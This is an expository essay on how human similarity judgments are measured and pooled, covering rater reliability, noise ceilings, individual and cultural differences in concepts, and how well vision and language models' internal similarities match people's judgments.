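Single choices are also much noisier than the similarities that researchers compute from them. Zheng and colleagues collected two or three answers to every possible triplet of 48 objects. Their statistical model predicted only 59.2% of the choices, but its similarities for pairs of objects correlated at 0.90 with those computed from people's answers. Each pair occurs in 46 triplets, so its similarity is an average over about 115 answers. In the full THINGS collection, each pair has only about eight answers. If people keep a pair together a third of the time, a percentage based on eight answers has a standard error of 17 points. This is why researchers use a fitted model instead of the raw percentages.

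### What averaging does

Averaging ratings across judges raises reliability because the judges' individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each rating is the sum of a score that all judges share and an error unique to that judge and item. A single-judge reliability of 0.3 means that 30% of the variance in ratings comes from the shared scores and 70% from error. Averaging ten independent judges leaves the shared variance at 0.3 and cuts the error variance from 0.7 to 0.07, so the reliability of the average is 0.3/0.37, or 0.81.

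The Spearman–Brown formula gives the result for any number of judges k, where r is the reliability of one:

R_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Researchers use the Spearman-Brown formula to work out how reliable the average of several judges' ratings is, or how many judges they need. If the average correlation between pairs of judges is 0.3, a reliability of 0.90 requires 21 judges, and 0.95 requires 45.

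Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, complained that researchers who use averages usually report only the reliability of single ratings. They tested the formula on WordSim-353, a 2001 set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had rated each pair, and researchers use only the average. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Alpha between the two sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. For the original ratings, they calculated reliabilities of 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the average.

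The Spearman–Brown formula predicted the whole curve well from only two ratings per pair, so a researcher doesn't need to repeat a study to estimate the reliability of its averages. The formula works only for averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no similar one for majority votes, which *Cat, Rat, Meow* used to label its triplets. To estimate the reliability of majority votes, a researcher has to collect a second set of votes or simulate one by resampling the first.

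They recommend reporting the reliability of both a single rating and the average rating. This seems right, because with enough judges the average will be stable even if any two of them barely agree, so it can be highly reliable even when the question is vague.

### Correcting a model's correlation

If the average of ten judges' ratings has a reliability of 0.81, it still contains some error, so a model that reproduced the judges' shared scores exactly would correlate with that average at only √0.81 = 0.90. *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this square root as its noise ceiling. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.45 by 0.90 gives a corrected correlation of 0.50.

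This is a case of Charles Spearman's correction for unreliability, from 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

A network that always produces the same similarities has a reliability of 1, so only the human reliability matters. If a language model's ratings vary from run to run, the researcher also needs to know the model's reliability.

The correction can be large when judges disagree a lot. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and each photograph received 7.4 ratings on average. The researchers repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, and the averages of the two halves correlated at only 0.36. This is the reliability of half the ratings, and Spearman–Brown with k = 2 raises it to 0.53 for the full set. The ceiling is the square root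 of that, about 0.73. A model that correlated at 0.26 with the average ratings therefore has a corrected correlation of about 0.36 (0.26 / 0.73).

Using the wrong reliability can greatly inflate the corrected correlation. If the researcher in the earlier example corrected 0.45 with the single-judge reliability of 0.3, the result would be 0.82 instead of 0.50. If the estimated reliability is too low by chance, the corrected correlation can even exceed 1.

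Spearman also assumed that the errors in the two sets of scores were unrelated to each other and to the true scores. Similarity judges, however, often share influences that act like related errors. For example, everyone who rates countries from an all-European list sees the same context, and averaging their ratings doesn't cancel out its effect on a pair. The formulas treat that effect as part of the true score. A corrected correlation of 0.50 is therefore an estimate of how well the model would match an unlimited number of similar judges in the same conditions. If those judges fall into groups with different views, their average may not describe anyone's concepts.

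### The wrong human ceiling for word similarity

For years, researchers tested models on word pairs by correlating each model's scores with the average human rating. As a ceiling, they used the correlation between two individual people, which was far too low.

Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) report in *SimLex-999* that pairs of raters on WordSim-353 correlated at 0.61 on average. A model from 2012 correlated at 0.71 with the average over all raters, which put it above the usual human ceiling. Hill and colleagues noted that it might be more appropriate to compare each rater with the average of the others, which raised the ceiling to 0.76. They still concluded that there was little to learn from further improvements on WordSim-353.

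Even 0.76 is below the ceiling, since a single rater's scores contain errors that a model's needn't have. With r = 0.59 for one rater, the formulas above predict a correlation of about 0.75 between one person and the average of 12 others, close to the observed figure. They predict 0.97 for a model without error, so the 2012 model was about 26 points below the ceiling, although the standard comparison put it 10 points above.

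Hill and colleagues built SimLex-999 as a harder test, with 666 noun pairs, 222 verb pairs and 111 adjective pairs. They recruited 500 people, and about 50 rated each pair from 0 to 6. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.67. The dataset's page at Cambridge's Computer Laboratory lists a correlation of 0.78 between one person's ratings and the average of the rest, with a note that this may be the fairer comparison. The page also lists a model that reached 0.76.

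| Comparison | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| One person with the average of the others | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Model said to pass or approach human agreement | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Best possible model with the average (calculated) | 0.97 | about 0.99 |

The last figure for SimLex-999 assumes that at least 36 people rated each pair, the minimum left after exclusions. It is also approximate, because it comes from applying the Spearman–Brown formula to rank correlations.

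*Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) proposed comparing the average ratings of two groups of people instead. For 170 verb pairs that appeared in both SimLex-999 and another dataset, the two groups' averages correlated at 0.92. For nouns, the paper reports 0.96 to 0.97. These correlations are much closer to the real limit on a model's score, but still slightly below it because both averages contain error. If the two groups were equally reliable and measured the same thing, a model without error could reach √0.92 = 0.96 on the verbs.

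Other researchers kept the older comparisons. *Multi-SimLex* (2020), which has 1,888 pairs per language, reports both the agreement between pairs of raters and the agreement between each rater and the average of the others, and considers the second a better upper bound for models. *Card-660* (2018) criticised an older dataset of rare words because its raters agreed so little that many models easily exceeded their agreement. *Card-660* replaced it with pairs chosen by experts, and agreement was about 0.90. Low agreement is a good reason to improve a dataset, but a model that exceeds it may still have room to improve.

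Comparing a model with one person makes sense if the question is whether the model could take the place of an additional rater. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge scored 168 images. The judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of the four people, and each person's at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. The paper concludes that a fifth person wouldn't be more reliable than the automatic judge. That may be true, but the same figures imply that the highest possible correlation with the four-person average is about 0.90, so the judge still misses much of what the four people agree on.

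Reported agreement also depends on which raters are excluded. Hill and colleagues excluded 99 of their 500 raters, mostly because their ratings agreed poorly with other people's or lowered overall agreement. For *Multi-SimLex*, researchers repeatedly removed the rater with the lowest agreement, as long as more than ten remained and the lowest score kept rising. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) instead excluded people whose two arrangements of the same faces weren't reliably correlated. Checking people's consistency with themselves is a safer way to remove careless answers, because it doesn't exclude someone for consistently holding an unusual view.

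### Agreement within and between groups

High agreement within one group doesn't guarantee that another group would give the same answers. Wong and colleagues tested this with four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. People in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos and chose from the same emotion labels. The method would also work for similarity judgments.

Wong and colleagues extended kappa by comparing each person's answer with answers from another city. If people in the two cities share the same view, this cross-replication kappa should be about as high as the kappas within each city. For sadness, it nearly was: kappa was 0.47 between Mexico City and Budapest, compared with 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest.

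For contentment, by contrast, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over ten people would have reliabilities of about 0.89 and 0.95. Either city's data would look like excellent ground truth on its own, even though it would be useless for predicting the other city's answers.

Cross-replication kappa can be low because two groups differ or because people within each group disagree. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' own kappas, as in Spearman's correction. For awe, kappa was 0.12 within both Mexico City and Budapest, and 0.08 between them. The corrected figure is 0.69, so the two cities' average answers were probably fairly similar even though agreement between individuals was low.

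Instructions can affect ratings as much as the choice of judges does. The people who rated WordSim-353 could give a high score to words that were merely related, so "clothes" and "closet" got 8.0 out of 10. SimLex-999 raters were told to ignore such associations, and they gave the same pair 1.96. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. Among pairs that other researchers had classed as associated but not similar, or as unrelated, the old and new ratings correlated at only 0.38, although the original averages had a reliability of 0.95. More raters under the original instructions would have made the score for "clothes" and "closet" more precise, but no better as a measure of similarity.

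## When people disagree, is it error or a difference in concepts?

People who disagree about similarity may all be giving noisy reports of the same thing. Colón and Rogers, in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, call this the assumption of universality. On this view, healthy adults share one mental structure, and each rating of a pair is the shared similarity plus a random error that averaging cancels.

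People may instead belong to groups that hold different similarities. The average then settles on a mixture of the groups' values, which may not match any of them. As an invented example, suppose half the judges compare things by kind and the other half by what goes with what:

| Pair | Judges who go by kind | Judges who go by what goes together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
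| Dog, sheep | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Dog, bone | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |

The two groups put the pairs in opposite orders. Averaging their ratings makes the dog most similar to the sheep, which nobody in either group believes. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because two large samples would produce nearly the same averages.

Majority votes can form a circle even when each person's choices are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three items by similarity to a dog as wolf, sheep, bone, another as sheep, bone, wolf, and a third as bone, wolf, sheep. By two votes to one, the group ranks wolf above sheep, sheep above bone, and bone above wolf. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) suggests that this could explain circular choices in a pooled set of image-similarity judgments. Nobody can check this, because the data don't record which answers came from the same person.

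### How many versions of a finch?

One way to distinguish error from a difference in concepts is to ask each person the same question twice. If disagreement is only random error, people should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with 1,799 American online workers. Half judged ten animals and half judged ten politicians. Each person had a single target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others from the same set was more similar to it. They judged all 36 pairs twice and made the same choice 88% of the time. The paper reports that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across targets, and concludes that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

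That conclusion can't be right if the figures are percentages of matching answers. When a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. The 33% must be on some other scale, perhaps agreement beyond chance. If so, an average of 50% would mean that two people gave the same answer about 75% of the time. People would still agree with themselves more often, at 88%, but the gap would be 13 points rather than 38.

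To count the versions of each concept, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups. The model initially favors few groups. After placing n people, it puts the next one in an existing group of x people with probability x/(n + 1), or in a new group with probability 1/(n + 1). It then adjusts these probabilities using people's answers, assuming that members of a group answer alike apart from the amount of noise implied by the 88%. With up to 100 people per target, the model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

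Some versions will be missing from any sample, so the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed:

total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people form 12 groups, of which four have one member and two have two members, the estimate is 12 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 16. With a refined version of the formula, the estimates went up to about 50.

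I would not lean on the larger totals.

The counts depend heavily on groups with one member, and anyone who answered carelessly could form such a group. The model also assumes that everyone is equally noisy. Because the repeats came in the same session, memory may have inflated the 88% consistency figure, which would make some noise look like a difference in concepts. Marti and colleagues think their counts are more likely to be too low, since a few dozen questions can't pick up finer differences, but both problems could be present.

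The chance that two random people share the same version of a concept is a more robust measure than the number of versions, because rare versions barely affect it. If 80% of people share one version and ten other versions have 2% each, there are 11 versions, but two people match 64% of the time. In the data, this chance ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. So most pairs of people share a version for some of the animals, but for none of the politicians.

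In a separate experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and their answers produced similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They may have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" rather than about seals.

Researchers can't rely on judges to notice such disagreements. In the similarity experiment, people also guessed how many others in 100 would agree with each answer. They tended to guess about two-thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%.

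### Same kind or same scene

Psychologists know more about one difference, which is that some people match things by kind (taxonomically) and others match things that belong in the same scene (thematically). Simmons and Estes (2008), in *Individual differences in the perception of similarity and difference*, gave students 30 sets of three words, such as bee, fly and honey, and asked which of the last two was more similar to the first. They classed students who chose one type of match at least 21 times as taxonomic or thematic, and the rest as mixed. In a later experiment, students rated one pair at a time instead.

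| Task | Students | Taxonomic | Thematic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the "most similar" | 35 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| Choose the one most "like" the target | 35 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| Choose the most similar, and the most different about 20 minutes apart | 55 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| Choose the most similar and the most different in succession | 32 | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Rate one pair at a time | 35 | 40% | 23% | 37% |

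When students simply chose the most similar word, they picked the thematic match 54% of the time on average. Fewer than a quarter of them were undecided, though the pooled data look like a near tie. If all the students had been equally torn between the two kinds of match, about 96% would have counted as mixed in the choice tasks.

In the rating experiment, Simmons and Estes matched the words for frequency, association and how often they occur together. They paired "dungeon", for example, with "basement", which is the same kind of thing, and with "torture", which belongs to the same scene. All three groups gave roughly equal ratings to pairs of the same kind but disagreed about pairs that shared a scene. Pooling ratings is therefore safer for pairs of the same kind.

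Dedre Gentner and Sarah Brem argued in 1999 that thematic choices are mistakes, in which people confuse going together with being alike. They told people to choose the match of the same kind and gave them one or two seconds to answer. People wrongly chose thematic matches more often than unrelated words, especially when they had only one second. Simmons and Estes found some support for this view, since students who reported less enjoyment of thinking gave more thematic ratings. But students who agreed that two things are similar if they occur in the same scenario also gave more thematic ratings. The two factors together explained 22% of the variation among 35 students, so some students may have been confused while others considered things that go together similar.

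Even a deliberate thematic choice doesn't prove that someone has a different concept. A person who matches a pencil with an eraser surely knows that pens are also for writing, and may just understand "similar" differently. Some instructions allow more than one interpretation. Those in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, for example, let participants pick the odd one out by meaning or by appearance. The difference also seems to matter outside the rating task. In a study co-written by the psychologist Gary Lupyan, people who favoured taxonomic links among animals also favoured them among artefacts, and pairs with different preferences did worse on a communication task.

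### Experts and cultures

The wording of a question can create what looks like a cultural difference. Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, describe research with the Itza' Maya of Guatemala. When researchers asked them to sort animals by which were most "similar", the Itza' showed little consensus. Some put horses with cows rather than tapirs because tapirs don't carry loads, while others put tapirs with cows because people don't eat horses at festivals. But when the researchers asked which animals "go together by nature", the Itza' sorted them much as people in other cultures do. American students sorted about the same way under either wording.

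Medin and Atran use the cultural consensus model to test whether a group shares one view before they pool its answers. The researcher measures agreement between every pair of judges and looks for a single factor that explains most of it. Each judge gets a score for how closely they follow the consensus, and the expected agreement between two judges is the product of their scores. For example, two judges with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 should have an agreement of 0.56. If their agreement is 0.70, they share something that the rest of the group doesn't. Pooling is justified if one factor dominates and everyone's score on it is clearly positive. The judges in the dog example would fail this test because the two groups would have scores of opposite sign.

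A group can pass this test and still contain real differences. In a 1997 study, 24 tree experts from the Chicago area sorted 48 species, and their groupings showed a consensus under the model. But the taxonomists' groupings correlated at 0.97 with the scientific classification, while landscapers made groups such as street trees and shade trees. Maintenance workers often had a group for "weed trees", which grow where they aren't wanted and drop branches.

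In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 experts and 20 students how good an example of a tree each species was. The experts rated tall trees higher and weedy ones lower, whereas familiarity accounted for nearly all of the explained variation in the students' ratings. Few students had heard of the Amur maple, but they ranked it first, probably because they knew other maples. The experts ranked it 46th. The three kinds of expert agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.81. These were ratings of typicality rather than similarity, but they suggest that students are a poor source of ground truth for a subject they know little about.

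People can also agree about similarity and still have different concepts. Lynch and colleagues describe a study by Scott Atran in which both the Itza' and students in Michigan judged small perching birds, such as sparrows, to be among the most similar to other birds. The students considered these the truest birds, but the Itza' chose turkeys, which they found beautiful and tasty.

### Shared attributes, personal weights

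Researchers can also test for individual differences by predicting new answers. If people differ only by chance, knowing who is answering shouldn't improve the predictions. *Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* reports that it does for odd-one-out choices among everyday objects, in a study of 779 people in the United States. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* uses a model in which everyone shares the same attributes but gives them different priorities. In a test on accents, people's first language affected how they heard the differences.

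Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, compared models of how people's judgments differ. One had no individual differences, and another let people give shared dimensions different positive weights. A third let people reverse a dimension, and another added personal quirks about single items. For 504 people picking the odd one out among faces, estimating a person's weights from 20 answers raised accuracy in predicting their other answers from 58.8% to 65.0%. Letting people reverse dimensions added essentially nothing in most of the face-similarity datasets.

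When people rated how much they liked artworks, 28% leaned the opposite way from the population on abstract versus figurative art. But these ratings don't measure which works people found similar, and the share was much smaller in another sample of raters.

Two people whose weights are all positive can still rank similarities in opposite orders. In the ugly duckling example, the orange could therefore be closer to the banana for one person and to the basketball for another.

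Colón and Rogers looked for distinct groups of people instead of continuous weights. For each category of computer-generated images (faces, places and objects), 39 to 47 people each answered about 600 questions. The researchers built a separate space for each person and grouped people whose spaces were alike. They found three groups for faces and two each for places and objects. One group organised faces by race, gender and age. Another used race and the setting of the picture but ignored gender and age.

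The number of groups is weak evidence on its own. Colón and Rogers chose it using a score that compares each person's own group with the next nearest one, so the method always yields at least two groups. Predictions of individual answers are a better test. For faces and objects, the spaces of people in the same group predicted a person's choices better than the spaces of people outside it. For places there was no reliable difference, so those two groups may not be real. In all three categories, a person's own space predicted their choices best.

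### Why average at all?

Most of these differences are variations on a view that people largely share. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* compared how 16 people arranged objects. Of the 120 correlations between pairs of people, 118 were significantly above zero. The one outlier reported arranging the objects by shape instead of by category. When people agree this much, an average obscures their differences but still roughly represents nearly everyone's judgments.

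Individual data are also noisy. In Higashi's study of face arrangements, a model that combined a person's earlier answers with what other people's answers had in common predicted that person's later answers better than the earlier answers alone did. If a researcher must use one number for a whole population, the average has the smallest expected squared error. But it is a mistake to treat the average as the view of a typical person without checking that such a person exists.

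People who label data for language models have had the same debate. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) called the belief that every example has one correct label one of the "myths" of annotation. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked people how strongly one sentence supported another, and found that disagreements often persisted even when they collected more ratings or gave people more context. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that researchers should keep this variation in their data, training and evaluation. None of this work covered similarity judgments, but its proposals are easy to apply to them.

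### Scoring against the spread of answers

The usual score doesn't account for how much people's choices vary. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, scores 162 networks by how often their odd-one-out choices match those of individual participants. A network gets no credit for predicting that people will disagree about a triplet.

To give such credit, the researcher needs a probability for each answer. One way to get it is to turn the network's similarities s into probabilities q:

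q(pair) = exp(s/T) / (sum of exp(s/T) over the three pairs)

T controls how strongly the probabilities favor one option. The table uses T = 0.2 with two invented networks and the items dog, wolf and bone.

| Odd one out | People | Network A: cosine of remaining pair | Network A: probability | Network B: cosine of remaining pair | Network B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone | 60% | 0.70 | 50% | 0.90 | 91% |
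| Wolf | 35% | 0.65 | 39% | 0.30 | 4.5% |
| Dog | 5% | 0.40 | 11% | 0.30 | 4.5% |

Both networks choose the bone, so each matches 60% of people. A score that uses the whole distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q), where p is the share of people who gave each answer. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. For network A it is

0.60 ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.39) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.11) = 0.03

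For network B it is 0.47, mostly because B gives so little probability to the wolf, which 35% of people chose.

The score depends heavily on T. With T = 1, network B's score improves to 0.16, although none of its similarities have changed. Researchers should therefore fit T for each network on separate triplets. No value of T would make B match people exactly, though, because its cosines are the same for an answer that 35% of people gave and one that 5% gave.

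Estimating p requires many answers to the same triplet, such as the roughly 40 per triplet that Hebart and colleagues collected for their two sets of repeats. With only one answer per triplet, a researcher can average −ln q over the answers people gave. Over many triplets, this average also tends to be lowest when the network gives each answer the right probability.

### Scoring against groups

A distribution doesn't show whether 60% of people always choose the bone or everyone chooses it 60% of the time. If researchers know who gave each answer, they can score the network against each group separately. The table gives these scores, calculated as Spearman's rank correlations, for the earlier ratings of the dog with the wolf, the sheep and the bone.

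| Network's order, most similar to the dog first | Average of all judges | Judges who go by kind | Judges who go by what goes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, sheep, bone | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Sheep, wolf, bone | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The network that matches the average perfectly doesn't match either group, while the one that matches half the judges perfectly gets only 0.5 against the average. (Three pairs are far too few for a real evaluation.)

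The researcher should define the groups before looking at the network's scores. With a dozen groups, a network will probably match one of them quite well by luck, so reporting only the best match would be misleading. Groups can be based on people's backgrounds, such as landscapers and taxonomists, or on their answers to a separate set of questions like those of Simmons and Estes. In their experiments, the taxonomic share ranged from 31% to 62% among students at a single university, so a network's score against the pooled answers could change with the next group of students, even if its score against each type of judge stayed the same.

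## How well do models' internal similarities match people's?

On the THINGS odd-one-out judgments, guessing scores 33% and the noise ceiling is about 67%. Several well-known image networks score between 44% and 50% with unadjusted embeddings. After researchers adjust the embeddings to fit human judgments, some of the same networks exceed 60%. Researchers call both figures human alignment, but only the first measures how well the networks' original embeddings match people's judgments.

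### Early comparisons

Peterson and his co-authors ran one of the first large comparisons, using their six sets of 120 photographs. According to *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025), unadjusted similarities explained roughly 20% to 60% of the variance in human ratings, depending on the photographs. For pictures of vehicles, learning one weight per dimension raised the share from 51% to 58% on data left out of the fitting. The unadjusted figure depends heavily on the network and the formula, though. Bavaresco and colleagues computed unadjusted similarities for the same photographs with a single classifier, and these explained 29% of the variance for vehicles and only 7% for furniture.

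Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a much wider range of networks to find out what affects the match. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test classifiers, was barely correlated with its accuracy on the human triplets (r = 0.10).

They then compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Scores varied considerably with the training objective but little with the arrangement of layers, and larger networks didn't score higher. The pattern was similar for two sets of judgments people made by arranging items on a screen, so it wasn't specific to triplets.

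Some networks learn without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Those also trained to separate different photographs came closer to people's similarity judgments, but were less accurate at classifying ImageNet images.

Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, also matched people better, but consistently so only after fitting to human data. The caption-trained networks then all scored about 60% to 61%, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that more data alone was unlikely to close the gap, which seems a fair reading of those figures.

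### From triplets to dimensions

A single score doesn't show where a network and people differ. To find out, researchers can reduce each set of choices to a short list of dimensions that people can name.

Each object gets a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The chance of each odd-one-out answer then comes from the formula given earlier for turning a network's similarities into probabilities, with T set to 1.

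A program starts with random numbers and adjusts them to best predict the recorded choices, while keeping most at or near zero. It drops dimensions that matter for hardly any object. Since no number is negative, one dimension can't cancel out another, which makes it easier to name a dimension from the objects with the highest values on it.

Here is an invented result with three dimensions:

| Object | Food | Round | Sport |
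|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Basketball | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The similarities are 2 for the orange and banana, 1 for the orange and basketball, and 0 for the banana and basketball. The formula predicts that 67% of people will pick the basketball as the odd one out, 24% the banana and 9% the orange.

Fixed numbers like these can explain some apparent effects of context. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might put a tomato with milk when the third item is a table, but not when it is wine. This requires only that milk be more similar to wine than to a tomato.

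*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* applied this method to people and to VGG-16, an older image classifier. The human data were the 4.7 million choices from THINGS. For the network, the researchers computed the odd one out in 20 million triplets, drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network, and the human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55.

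The dimensions were less alike than this suggests. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly about meaning, mainly about appearance, or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network's were mostly about appearance or a mixture. Other networks had the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions.

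The researchers also paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. The correlations reached 0.80, but even a good match could be misleading. One human dimension consistently gave high values to animals, while its counterpart in the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh.

They then removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same odd one out for different reasons. For example, given an orange, a lemon and a hammer, a person might choose the hammer because the other two are fruit, while the network chooses it because the other two are round. Odd-one-out accuracy counts this as agreement. The difference affects the score only when a triplet includes something round that isn't a fruit.

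The visual bias doesn't necessarily make VGG-16 a poor model of human vision. The network learned to name objects, and people may also rely mainly on appearance when they recognise a dog at a glance. But when asked what a dog is similar to, they can use everything else they know about dogs.

### Coarse, fine and class-boundary similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in Nature in November 2025, tested whether networks match people better on some kinds of similarity than others. The researchers collected odd-one-out judgments from 473 people and called the dataset Levels. It has three kinds of triplet, all made from ImageNet photographs:

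- Coarse triplets show pictures from three different categories.
- Fine triplets show three pictures from the same category.
- Class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another.

Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers scored networks against the majority answer. They also used a method called AligNet to train the networks to be more human-like.

| Triplets | Networks before AligNet | Networks after AligNet | One person against the majority of four others |
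|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before the extra training, ImageNet classifiers did very well on class boundaries, as expected, since they had been trained to separate those classes. On coarse triplets, one of them scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. Training requires a classifier to separate lizards from both dogs and leaves, but not to place lizards closer to dogs than to leaves. This classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

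For AligNet, the researchers first fitted an adjustment to SigLIP, another network trained on captioned pictures, so that it predicted the THINGS judgments better. Next, they used the adjusted network to compute a probability for each possible answer to 10 million new triplets of ImageNet photographs. They then trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings. These networks learned from simulated human judgments, which are much cheaper than real ones.

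The networks improved most on coarse triplets, and their representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. They also became better at predicting which triplets people find hard. For coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now out of date, scored about as well as the better vision networks did without AligNet.

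Some of the paper's larger numbers need careful interpretation. It reports that one network's correlation with human arrangements rose more than 14-fold, but a correlation can't exceed 1, so that network must have started below about 0.07.

The human figures in the table are also too low to serve as a ceiling, although the paper calls two of them a noise ceiling. Like the word-pair figures, they compare one person with a group, and a model can match a group more closely than one person does. On the earlier candelabra triplet, one person will match the majority of four others 51% of the time, with ties broken at random, while a model that always picks the candelabra will match the majority of five people 75% of the time. The scores of 66% to 69% on coarse triplets could therefore leave plenty of room for improvement.

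### Dimensions that many networks share

AligNet also made the networks' similarities more like one another's. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found a related pattern in 162 networks, most of which were never trained on human similarity judgments.

The researchers computed each network's similarities between 22,248 photographs and reduced them to 50 dimensions. They then looked for each dimension's counterpart in every other network and averaged how well the pairs matched. This universality score, corrected for chance, is near 0 for a dimension found in only one network and near 1 for a dimension found in all of them. The highest score was 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same network gave a typical score of only 0.84, so a score of 1 was not attainable.

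Networks with more universal dimensions predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The more universal half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices, and the less universal half predicted 37%.

That difference is reliable, but neither half matches people well. The universal half's accuracy is only a quarter of the way from guessing to the ceiling of about 67%. AlexNet, a much older classifier, reached 50% with its full embeddings in tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues. Most of the information that predicts human choices must either have been lost when the researchers reduced the networks to 50 dimensions and split them in two, or depend on both halves together.

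Removing a less universal dimension changed a network's similarities about as much, on average, as removing a universal one. So a network can share its most human-like dimensions with many others while much of its organisation is specific to it.

A network's size and ImageNet accuracy didn't predict its universality, and neither its architecture nor its training data explained it. The researchers suggest that some dimensions recur across networks because they reflect the visual world, which also shaped human vision. But people chose the photographs these networks learned from, and usually the tasks too, so the dimensions could partly reflect what people find worth photographing and labelling. Extra training on human similarity judgments made eight of nine networks more universal, which fits either explanation.

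### Language models and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can either compare a language model's embeddings or ask it questions. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the embeddings that models formed while inferring concepts from a prompt. These embeddings predicted human similarity judgments well, even though the models had learned only from text.

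*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) took the second approach. The researchers asked each of 77 models 35,000 triplet questions, built a space from each model's answers, and compared it with one built from human answers. These spaces describe the models' answers, and the models' embeddings might be organised differently.

The study also treats choosing the item closer to a target as equivalent to picking the odd one out, which isn't quite right. Most people would say an orange is more similar to a basketball than a banana is, but they would probably still pick the basketball as the odd one out.

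Sparse autoencoders offer a third way to measure similarity inside a language model. If their features stand for meaningful things, two words should be similar when they activate many of the same features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number active for either word:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

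Unlike Tversky's contrast model, this index counts every active feature the same, however strongly the word activates it.

Researchers placed words such as "hawk" and "penguin" in the sentence "This is a …", grouped them by similarity, and checked how well the groups matched categories from classic psychology experiments. Feature overlap recovered the human categories slightly less well than cosine similarity did. It barely predicted which members people considered typical, with correlations near zero for most categories. It matched the model's cosine similarities more closely than it matched people's judgments.

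The main results come from a model with only 270 million parameters, but the trends were broadly the same in models with up to 27 billion. A more serious limitation is that the human data record category membership and typicality rather than similarity. People can agree about similarity while disagreeing about typicality, as the Itza' and the Michigan students did about birds, so the near-zero correlations are weak evidence about similarity.

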